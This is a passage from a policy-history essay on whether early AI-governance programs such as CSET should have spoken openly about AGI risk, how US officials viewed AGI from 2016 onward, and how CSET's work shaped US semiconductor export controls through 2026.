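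Habryka worried mainly about people hiding their ties to one another. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, he says he had often heard of people in Washington who recruited fellow effective altruists into important policy jobs and asked them to keep quiet about how well they knew each other. OliviaJ recalled that a few people in AI governance, outside Washington and not central to the field, had asked her to play down their friendship if anyone asked. These accounts are the most serious evidence of concealment on either side because they describe requests to mislead. But they are partly second-hand, and neither speaker connects them with CSET, whose leaders' earlier jobs at Open Philanthropy and Oxford were public knowledge.

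Habryka thought the case for openness became much stronger after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruist causes and, by Habryka's account, had come close to winning favourable regulation in Washington. Habryka argued that a fraud on that scale gave the public good reason to ask who in this network knew whom. Nobody had that reason in 2020, so it would be unfair to judge the early programs as though they had ignored it.

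OliviaJ and Habryka both said they were glad that Politico had published its stories. OliviaJ wished that the people concerned had disclosed their ties first, and she thought the exposure had so far barely obstructed their work. If she was right, the secrecy had gained them little. Habryka feared that discovery could still be damaging, because a public that discovers a hidden alliance may start to see it everywhere.

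### What the staff believed

The best reply to the people who fear AGI is that nobody can conceal a belief they do not hold, and one of Leahy and Gabe's readers made it. Their essay had imagined Open Philanthropy announcing that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that otherwise there was a greater than 10 percent chance that everyone would die. The reader asked whether most people at the foundation, or on the safety teams of AI companies, actually believed this. If they did not, a rule that everyone should confess would turn honest disagreement into evidence of "secret dishonesty".

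The reply is convincing for much of CSET's staff. Open Philanthropy did not require grantees to share its focus. CSET employed specialists in China, data science and immigration, and a person can spend years on visa rules without forming any view about AGI. An analyst like that was not being dishonest by leaving AGI out of a report, because they had no view on it to hide.

Uncertainty is another defence. In the debate after Soares's essay, one critic put the risk from AI at about 25 percent and said he could not honestly just tell officials to stop development, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. Someone in 2019 who gave AGI a small chance of arriving within 20 years might have had even more trouble turning that estimate into advice. But they could still have told an official about the small chance, and people who fear AGI would say that this was all they were asking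 for.

The defence is weaker for the people in charge. Matheny and Toner both knew why the foundation had paid. But they could have known its reasons without sharing them, or shared its concern without expecting AGI soon. No forecast by either of them from 2019 has come to light. Private notes or emails from that time would be much better evidence than anything they or their critics have said since.

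In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka describes a hearing at which a senator who had already mentioned apocalyptic risks from AI asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny, by Habryka's account, replied, "I don't know". Habryka regarded this as evasive. It may also have been true, since hardly anyone who has studied the question can answer it confidently. A fuller reply would have included how worried Matheny was, which the senator was plainly prepared to hear, having raised the subject.

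People in this community sometimes use the onion test. A speaker need not volunteer every strange belief, but a listener who later learned all of them should not be surprised. Most of CSET's analysts would probably have passed. If its founding leaders privately took AGI as seriously as their funder did, they might have passed with an official who had looked up the centre's funding, but probably not with one who had read only the reports.

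### Where the two complaints conflict

The two groups disagree about what happened as well as what should have happened. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe complained that people around Open Philanthropy would not speak plainly about AGI, while Politico's critics complained that the same network had made Washington too interested in long-term risk. Both complaints can be partly true. For example, a fellow who pressed for licences for advanced AI but talked only about cyberattacks and foreign rivals would have promoted a policy inspired by AGI while hiding the reason for it.

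Both complaints are harder to apply to CSET before 2021. Its reports on visas and chips did not draw Congress into debates about superintelligence, so they did not do the damage that Politico's critics feared, though sceptics can still say that the money might have gone to research on biased algorithms or surveillance. People who fear AGI can easily document CSET's silence about it, but that silence was a failure of candour only if particular people believed something important and withheld it, and nobody has identified any such people.

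The groups could still both be right about different people. A director who expected AGI within decades, feared that nobody could control it and never told the officials he briefed would deserve Leahy and Gabe's complaint. An immigration researcher who had no opinion about AGI would deserve neither complaint, although a sceptic could fairly ask whether the funder was using that researcher's reputation for its own purposes. A believer in AGI who took a government job to push for AGI policies later, and hid that intention, would deserve both complaints.

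The two groups of critics differ more over the remedy than over the accusation. If CSET had told every official about AGI, people who fear AGI would have been pleased, but sceptics would have seen a respected Georgetown centre back a speculative idea. Both groups should have welcomed a smaller step, a sentence at the front of each report saying that the centre's main funder supported it out of concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This would not have committed the analysts to the funder's view. Any harm to the centre would have depended on how officials in 2019 reacted to the disclosure.

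## Whether officials would have listened to talk of AGI between 2016 and 2020

A sentence about catastrophic risk at the front of each CSET report would have achieved little if officials had laughed at it. Defenders of the early programs tend to think officials would have, and can point to Toner's remark in 2019 that people in Washington were sceptical about general AI. Critics reply that hardly anyone put the case to officials. Some people did try, and US government bodies recorded their own views on AGI in 2016, 2017 and 2021.

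### The White House report

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for comments on AI. Some of the 161 it received came from people openly worried about AGI. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that an AGI might find clever ways around human constraints. He thought machine learning researchers should learn from computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Bostrom proposed four research topics he considered ready for funding, including how to stop a learning system from resisting human interference. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

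Officials also heard from sceptics. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, told them that most people in the field were sceptical about superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on a mistaken belief that machines could become sentient.

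The government gave its own view that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council spent about a page on general AI. It saw a "broad chasm" between existing systems and general AI, and agreed with private-sector experts that it was at least decades away. In a footnote, the council cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, though it took 40.

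The council concluded that long-term fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding some research on longer-term capabilities. CSET's defenders justify near-term work in much the same way, so the White House had accepted their argument more than two years before CSET opened. It did so after inviting comments from the people most worried about AGI. Officials would probably have replied politely to a frank memo about AGI but changed little in response.

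The White House's and Open Philanthropy's forecasts were closer than this suggests, however. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years. In the same year Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and many people would call a 10 percent chance very unlikely. Transformative AI would also be easier to achieve than broad human intelligence. They differed mainly over how much a government should do about a small chance of an enormous change, and a think tank could have argued about that without asking officials to change their forecast.

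It could even have used the council's own evidence. The council's report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "very unlikely" by 2036.

The National Science and Technology Council also recommended watching for general AI. It wanted a government subcommittee to track AI milestones and report regularly to senior officials, and companies to warn the government when a milestone was close. Researchers at the White House's workshops had suggested what to look for. One sign would be a single system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, such as all the routine cleaning of a house. Another would be one method doing work that had previously needed several. A third would be progress on a specific technical problem. The one they most often named was transfer learning,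 in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to write Russian poetry much more quickly.

By 2020 GPT-3 could attempt many language tasks after seeing only a few examples of each, which was arguably progress on transfer learning. CSET explained GPT-3 to officials that year. CSET could also have compared GPT-3 with the White House's list and asked whether the government was still monitoring progress, without making its own prediction about AGI.

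MIRI called the White House report "very promising", and the report cited one of MIRI's papers. Obama told *Wired* that it would be prudent to have benchmarks for general intelligence, although he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He expected later generations to see general AI coming and "figure it out". The people who spoke openly in 2016 therefore got a serious hearing, a few citations and a plan for monitoring. But after the election, the officials who had signed the report left office, three months after it appeared. The executive order on AI that Trump signed in February 2019 did not mention general AI.

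### The Pentagon's scientific advisers

In January 2017, the Defense Department received a harsher assessment from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported that the group considered claims of an existential threat from AI "uninformed" at best. JASON attributed this opinion to "most computer scientists", as quoted in *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat are 'uninformed'*. Its assessment was therefore partly an account of the profession's views, and it agreed with what AAAI had told the White House.

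JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest" because the area was not advancing rapidly. It described AGI as a small research field whose following among futurists and science fiction writers was out of proportion to its results. A summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (2017) also quoted JASON's view that existing weapons were "not even a small step" towards the kind of autonomy an AGI would have.

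JASON kept AGI separate from deep learning, the method behind GPT-3 and its successors. It placed deep learning among the fast-moving areas that the Pentagon should track and fund. The separation looks worse now, because the systems that later led many politicians to take AGI seriously came from deep learning. But the advice was good, because an official who followed it and had staff watching deep learning closely would have been among the first to notice that the systems were becoming more general.

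The same scientists were quite worried about the safety of existing AI. They described deep neural networks as "almost unknowably intricate" and wrote that people had little intuition for how they fail. They doubted that engineers could check such systems with the usual software methods, and saw this as a serious obstacle to using AI in lethal weapons. Someone who warned the Pentagon about extinction in 2018 would have been contradicting the department's own advisers, but could have quoted them on unpredictable failures. This is some of the best evidence that CSET chose wisely when it wrote to NIST about reliability and later published *AI Accidents*.

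Pentagon leaders did have strong feelings about AI at the time, but not about AGI. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a former official recalls watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech in 2018 and noticing Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* on the shelf behind him. The department's leadership took it as a clear sign of what was at stake in AI. The book's subtitle refers to a quest for "the ultimate learning machine", which is fairly close to AGI, but the official remembers the lesson as being about China's ambitions. Later events may have influenced this memory, since the official was arguing that AGI was a military concern by the time he or she recounted it.

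### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), circulated that January, included a paragraph on general AI. The commission expected more general methods to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security if anyone achieved them. It thought breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but wanted the United States to study such systems and work towards building them. In the final version in March, the chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context* kept a passage headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", which contrasts the narrow skills of existing systems with human abilities.

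The forecast had barely changed since 2016. Yet a few paragraphs earlier in the draft, the commission wrote that hardly anyone five years before would have predicted the recent breakthroughs in language, and cited the GPT-3 paper. It did not consider whether this surprise should lower confidence in the forecast of "decades".

A respected think tank might have asked that question. NSCAI cited CSET's work on cyberattacks and on investment in AI, so its staff would very likely have seen a CSET paper on AGI. Critics of the silence can fairly call this a missed opportunity. But the paragraph about general AI contains nothing about keeping control of it. The commission took up the idea without much help from people who feared it, and its first recommendation was to pursue it, as those who worried about an attention hazard would have expected.

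### Warnings outside the official reports

Elon Musk made the best-known public warning to politicians in July 2017, when he told a meeting of the National Governors Association that AI was an "existential risk" and asked for early regulation. Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, said he was surprised by a proposal to regulate something before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, replied that Musk was wrong about existential risk and complained that people who made this argument seldom spelled it out.

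Musk's speech to the governors seems to have had little effect. California's SB 1047 wasn't introduced until 2024, after ChatGPT had changed the debate. Musk had ample access, having also raised his concerns with Obama, but he brought the governors no draft bill and had no policy staff to visit their offices afterwards. A program with CSET's budget and staff could have done much more, and nobody can tell from one speech how governors would have responded to such a program.

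Politicians who consulted experts would have found that they disagreed. Dafoe and Russell (2016) argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger deserved attention. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher whose article they were answering, insisted that scientists should judge such claims by data. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. A congressional aide who read this exchange could easily have decided to avoid the subject until the experts agreed.

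Some policy discussions were openly about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) describes one such meeting, whose participants thought it more useful to discuss dangerous scenarios than exact dates. They chose to focus on cyber security, near-term concerns about AI, and cooperation before AGI. So even at a meeting with AGI in its title, much of the effort went to problems that CSET could have studied. The meeting was meant mainly to start a conversation, and participants did not try to agree on proposals that an official could have adopted.

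In Britain, where researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had talked about these risks for years, politicians spoke of them sooner. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the United Nations in September 2019 that AI might bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Two years later, his government said in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI that does not pursue the aims people intend. So at least one Western government was willing to acknowledge the concern officially before ChatGPT came out. But it set up a body to test the most advanced models only afterwards, in 2023, which suggests that official recognition alone led to little action.

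### Open briefings since ChatGPT

By the mid-2020s US officials were regularly hearing about AGI, and in much stronger terms. In 2024 a report commissioned by the US government warned that AI might in the worst case become an "extinction-level threat to the human species", according to OODA Loop's summary. Seven years earlier, JASON had told another part of the government that such claims were uninformed. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, which had published the summary of JASON's study, held a forum on AGI in the US Capitol, according to its *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

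Members of Congress have also raised the subject themselves. At a House hearing in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether a country might lose control of its own system. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican, who suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. According to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the analyst Peter Wildeford judged the hearing to be the most serious discussion of AGI in Congress's history.

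The hearing's title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians", indicates that it was supposed to be about competition with China. Toner had testified on the same broad subject in 2019. A witness invited to talk about China can evidently raise loss of control, at least when the members are ready for it.

It is less certain how many members of Congress are ready to hear about AGI. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a writer using the name zroe1 spent a few hundred dollars having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for every member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The writer compared the scores with ratings of the members' political ideology and found that few members of either party took AGI seriously. By these scores,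 about 20 members did, which is less than 4 percent of Congress.

The 20 do not all want the same thing. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists Bernie Sanders, Richard Blumenthal and Bill Foster as worried about safety. Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, both Republicans, take AGI seriously but have publicly worried only about losing a race to China.

This is a useful but rough first attempt. The writer warns that the scoring is subjective and noisy, that politicians often change their minds, and that AI wrote much of the code with little checking. A search will also find more from members who talk constantly to reporters than from those who ask careful questions in closed briefings. The total depends on where one draws the line on a vague scale, and a different model might draw it elsewhere. People could test the scores by rating a sample of members themselves without seeing the model's answers.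 A 2026 estimate is that 40 sitting members have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. That standard is easier to meet, since a member can discuss AGI without believing it is coming.

ControlAI's briefings on extinction risk are a more direct test of open talk. By its own published figures, the group had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, and more than 100 had publicly backed its campaign by that December. Alfour sees this support as vindication. The two totals come from different dates, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. That would require knowing how many lawmakers refused a meeting, and how many listened and declined to sign. Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a law that an industry opposes.

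Even so, over 100 signatures suggest that at least some politicians will keep listening after they hear the word "extinction". In June 2025, *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* urged advocates to stop telling policymakers that AI was a big deal, because policymakers already knew, and to start telling them what to do about it.

### What later success can show about 2018

The success of the recent briefings does little to show whether officials were open to the argument in 2018. If they were, they would probably be open to it in 2025 as well, but even if officials had been completely closed to it, ChatGPT would probably have changed many minds.

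By 2025 a lawmaker could type a question into a chatbot and get an answer that no computer could have given in 2018. The heads of the largest AI companies were saying AGI was close, and well-known scientists had signed public warnings about extinction. Someone warning a senator about AGI in 2018 would have had to rely on a book by a philosopher, some laboratory examples and expert forecasts that ranged from 2030 to centuries away. If the senator had checked with AAAI, the answer could have been that the worry was misplaced.

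The failures of 2016 and 2017 are weak evidence too. JASON was summarising the views of computer scientists, and nobody asked it how the Pentagon should prepare for a 10 percent chance that those scientists were wrong. Few of the people who raised AGI with officials in those years had much standing in national security, but Matheny had run the intelligence community's research agency and Danzig had run the Navy. If either had told a few senior officials in private that he took AGI seriously, the officials might have paid more attention to him than to a written comment from MIRI.

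The answer also depends on what counts as listening. Between 2016 and 2020 officials would plainly have heard someone out on AGI, because the White House did. They would have been much less likely to pass a licensing law. Some modest steps fall between the two, such as continuing the milestone reports, funding research on control, or asking companies to disclose their largest training runs. The White House had already recommended a version of the first two, so a think tank asking for them in 2019 would have been asking the government to act on its own recommendations.

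### Evidence that would help

Officials' correspondence from the time would be the best evidence. NSCAI's working papers might show who proposed the paragraph on general AI, whether anyone wanted to add a warning about control, and why the warning was left out. The White House's files might show what became of the milestone reports after January 2017. If staff kept asking for them and got no useful answers, they wanted something the think tanks failed to provide. If the reports were dropped without anyone noticing, Toner's account of a sceptical Washington would look stronger.

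Researchers could also interview the officials. Ed Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the 2016 report, and Terah Lyons, its executive secretary, would know how colleagues reacted to the submissions about AGI. The years since ChatGPT may lead officials to remember themselves as more far-sighted than they were, so it would help to ask first what they were working on in 2018 and to bring up AGI only afterwards.

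Someone could repeat zroe1's survey with less work by using public hearing transcripts and floor speeches from 2016 to 2020. An AI model could score them, and people could check the scores against the text. If a dozen members of Congress were already asking about general AI before ChatGPT, the claim that Congress was not ready would be hard to defend. If almost none were, that could mean either that members were unwilling to listen or that nobody had raised the subject, so researchers would still need to look at how the few members who did hear about it responded.

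Comparing countries might separate those two explanations. Britain is the obvious case, since its advocates spoke openly and its government acknowledged the risk of AGI in 2021. But Britain is also home to DeepMind, and its government is smaller and more centralised than that of the United States. A fair comparison would need several countries, including some where advocates spoke openly and were ignored. It would also need to cover budgets, staff and laws from before November 2022, when ChatGPT gave every government a reason to pay attention.

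## What the near-term work achieved on chips, immigration and government staffing

Officials who doubted AGI still had to decide what to do about Chinese chipmakers, foreign graduates and their own shortage of technical staff. The early programs, especially CSET, offered help with all three. The government adopted much of CSET's approach to chips, then went further than CSET had publicly advised. It did very little on immigration. Several of the researchers were soon working in the White House.

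### Why CSET focused on chipmaking machines

Once CSET had concluded that governments could control hardware but not AI research, it had to decide which hardware. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that a factory makes an advanced chip in hundreds of steps, using dozens of machines that add material to a thin silicon disk and remove material from it. In his December 2019 brief for CSET, Khan divided the supply chain into eight sectors, from basic research to distribution, and identified these machines as what China depended on foreigners for most.

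Supply was especially concentrated in photolithography. Only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips, and each cost more than $100 million. Nikon of Japan was ASML's only competitor in immersion lithography, the next best method. American and Japanese companies dominated several other kinds of equipment, which Khan called secondary choke-points.

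CSET's analysts and the experts they consulted thought money alone would not solve China's problem, because the critical shortage was practical know-how. Engineers learn this on the job and cannot get it from a blueprint or by taking a machine apart. Khan expected China to need foreign equipment for at least another decade. Without it, he thought, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to 90-nanometre chips or worse, when leading AI chips used 16 nanometres or less. He also warned that with controls, equipment makers would lose sales, some might move abroad as satellite companies had done, and China might retaliate.

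In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (April 2020), Khan and Flynn used this analysis to propose that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands start refusing licences for lithography machines able to make chips of 45 nanometres or less. The three countries already required these licences but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn estimated that refusing them would reduce China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent if advanced chips were given more weight.

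They also wanted democracies to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use and to refuse only military and surveillance customers. A Chinese company that can buy foreign chips has less reason to support a Chinese factory, and a government that controls the supply can cut off a particular buyer later. Controls on chipmaking machines work slowly, by limiting what China can make in future years. Blocking chip sales limits what Chinese companies can compute now, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market.

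Toner made the same distinction in her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She still considered the case for controlling chipmaking equipment such as EUV machines straightforward, and thought that controls on chips involved more trade-offs. She said that assessing any control means asking what the other country will do instead. Refusing to sell a country light bulbs is pointless because it can buy them elsewhere, but nobody else can supply an EUV machine.

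### The path to October 2022

The first Trump administration had started to use this choke-point before CSET published anything about it. In 2019 it worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. CNAS (2025) gives the administration full credit for this, and Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision as a first step towards their own proposal. In 2020 the administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on a trade blacklist.

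The Trump administration had also found a powerful legal tool in the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology. The administration's first restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei, in 2019, achieved little because suppliers said that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 it applied the rule to Huawei, and could then stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making the company's chips.

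CSET argued for doing this systematically. Khan followed his first brief with *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), a guide to existing policies, and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), which has a section on the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support controls on equipment. In March 2021 NSCAI recommended that the three countries presumptively refuse licences for machines able to make chips of 16 nanometres or less, including immersion tools (van Gerven, *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*). Khan had suggested presumptive denial in a footnote in 2019. But Matheny was both CSET's director and an NSCAI commissioner, so the commission's support was not an independent endorsement.

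The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. By 2021, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Jason Matheny, all from CSET, had joined the Biden administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at NSCAI. Even during the transition, they had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. Chhabra, who had co-written CSET reports on the subject, brought the departments together and played a key role in designing the policy.

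Biden approved the plan by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100, a much more powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August added to the urgency. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow.

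Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and NSCAI had been the two most influential institutions outside government in working out possible policies and their likely effects. The sequence of events supports him, because people who had published a proposal got the authority to carry it out and began almost at once. This is much better evidence of influence than the inclusion of testbeds in NIST's plan, since in that case CSET had only sent letters.

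CSET deserves less credit for the decision to confront China, which both administrations had made for their own reasons, and for the first use of the choke-point. Without CSET, the United States would very probably still have blocked China from getting EUV machines and punished Huawei. But it might well have taken longer to design controls on a whole country's access to many kinds of equipment, because someone had to know which machines mattered and who else sold them.

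The best-known part of the 2022 rules, the controls on AI chips, also departed from CSET's published advice. Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep selling chips for peaceful purposes, but the rules set a presumption against selling the best AI chips to anyone in China. According to The Wire China, officials developed these controls inside the government as an extension of the original plan. Their beliefs about AI help explain why they added them.

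### What the controls were for

Toner told 80,000 Hours that observers soon noticed the rules were rather poorly suited to their first stated aims, which concerned China's military and human rights abuses. Drones carry small chips rather than data-centre chips, and software that recognises faces or voices does not need an enormous cluster of processors. Officials then began to talk about China's ability to build very advanced AI. Toner thought this was the most sensible reason for the rules, since a government trying to limit that ability would want to prevent large accumulations of the best chips.

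Under the second Trump administration, the explanation for the policy changed again. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that winning meant having a larger share of the chip market. By that standard, every sale to China was a success, though it would previously have counted as a failure. Toner complained of "almost rug pulling" over the policy's aims.

Two of the officials involved have since said that advanced AI was a main concern from the beginning. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, Chhabra recalled that views about where language models were heading were a big focus in 2022. But he said the easiest thing for people to understand was that computers with these chips model nuclear explosions and help design weapons. He added that this was true, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

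McGuire gave a fuller account in a 2026 CFR podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He said the administration's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that the scaling laws would hold, meaning AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power. Some of his colleagues were certain of this, while he considered it a strong possibility. They all thought the controls would be worthwhile whether or not the scaling laws held.

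Both men were defending their own policy years later, and by then Chhabra worked for Anthropic, which wants strict controls. But the rules support their account. If officials had cared only about drones and surveillance cameras, they would have had little reason to single out chips built for data centres. They may instead have been worried about supercomputers for weapons design, a reason the government gave publicly, but Chhabra's remark suggests that this was not the main one.

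So officials kept quiet about one of their main reasons, which probably caused some of the early confusion. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, to sell in China. Officials then argued for months about how powerful a permitted chip could be. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed allowing one about as good as the A800, and the other agencies and the White House said no. Officials can't settle that argument with an aim such as preventing human rights abuses. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, they can at least estimate how much computing power a company could assemble.

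The later shift in chip policy toward market share is harder to blame on early silence about AGI. By 2025 the purpose of the earlier policy was public, and Sullivan spoke openly about the advantages frontier AI would bring. The new administration had different beliefs. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Someone who holds that view has little reason to give up Nvidia's Chinese sales, however clearly a previous government explained its aims. Nvidia's chief executive had also begun to negotiate directly with the president.

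At CSET, too, Khan and Flynn made no mention of AGI and justified their proposal with hypersonic missiles, nuclear weapons and surveillance. Their aim for equipment controls was still clear and easy to check: China should have to keep importing its best chips. Sacks's position is close to half of this proposal, because he also argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. But Khan and Flynn also wanted to withhold the machines that make the chips. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) takes nearly their view, attacking broad restrictions on chips but praising the Biden administration for bringing Japan and the Netherlands into controls on equipment.

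CSET's case for controlling chipmaking machines did not depend on AGI, and it gained support from people who would have rejected an argument that did. As McGuire's account shows, even officials who disagreed about the future of AI could agree on the policy. If CSET had based its case on AGI in 2019, officials might have agreed earlier on what the chip controls were supposed to prevent, but opponents would also have found it easier to dismiss the rules as science fiction, especially before ChatGPT, which came out a month after the announcement.

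### Changes to the rules since 2022

Successive governments have changed the rules on chips many times, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Commerce bans the A800 and H800 and extends the rules to foreign facilities of Chinese companies |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and on equipment made anywhere in the world, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands |
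| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for AI chips and controls some model weights |
| April to August 2025 | The Trump administration blocks Nvidia's H20, then allows sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Chips such as Nvidia's H200 become eligible for case-by-case review |
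| November 2026 | Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need licensed chips |

The January 2026 change replaced a presumption of denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The change applies only if exporters meet conditions such as American testing of the chips and proof that there are enough for U.S. buyers.

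The latest rule deals with a gap in the earlier ones, under which a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent time on one elsewhere. McGuire told CFR earlier in 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud without breaking the law. He said there had once been an argument for allowing this, because an American company could cut off a Chinese customer, but he no longer found it convincing.

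Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or with a parent company there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. The government counts linked sites together, so companies cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

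The government also extended its license requirement for exports of advanced chips to cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

A limit on the total computing power available to a customer makes most sense as a precaution against very capable models, and would do little to keep small chips out of drones. The government's announcement, BIS (2026), borrows the vocabulary of people who worry about AGI, referring to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", but doesn't express their worry. It uses the term where most people would say "artificial intelligence", and gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions. It does not explain what superintelligence is or why anyone should fear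 it.

Controls on chipmaking machines, which CSET had put first, have received less attention than controls on chips. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that country-wide controls had kept only the most advanced equipment from China, while toolmakers kept selling it large quantities of other highly capable machines. Ball (2025) told a House panel that large gaps remained. Toner thought officials had neglected these controls because they spent their limited time on chips. Her colleagues were asking why the government had granted so many licences.

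AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* describes how SMIC and Huawei used this gap, adapting older immersion machines to make chips close to the frontier, at high cost but much faster than American officials had expected. SMIC is now working on a 5-nanometre process, far more advanced than the 90 nanometres Khan had predicted, but his forecast assumed that China would lose access to the machines SMIC is using. CNAS (2026) supports a bill, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, that would ban the sale and servicing of immersion lithography and other critical tools for China's advanced factories. Khan had named immersion tools as a priority more than six years earlier.

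### Whether the controls pushed China to build its own

Critics say the controls gave China a reason to replace American technology. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad restrictions on American toolmakers have "turbocharged" China's effort to do so, because Chinese factories no longer trust American suppliers and are replacing them. ITIF also thinks the United States is hastening China's rise. If they are right, the policy might slow China for some years and then leave it with a chip industry that other countries can't cut off.

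Toner thinks controls on equipment made little difference to China's plans. She told 80,000 Hours that by 2015 at the latest, Chinese leaders assumed the United States would try to hold them back, and that American action against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 confirmed their assumption. She was less sure about the controls on chips, which China plainly disliked.

Two other CSIS papers support her on the timing. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the decisive change in Chinese thinking to April 2018, when strict American controls on ZTE persuaded China's leaders to treat chips as a matter of national security. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration issued its rules.

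This evidence shows that China wanted its own industry before 2022, but not that it would have moved as fast without the controls. Khan and Flynn's own figures suggest that equipment had been a low priority. China planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years, but by 2017 its national fund had put at most $1 billion into equipment and materials. A Chinese factory manager who could buy a proven American machine had little reason to try an inferior Chinese one, whatever the government wanted. By blocking sales of some American machines, the controls gave managers a reason to try Chinese ones. To measure the effect, researchers could compare how quickly Chinese factories switched to domestic versions of the blocked machines and of those still on sale.

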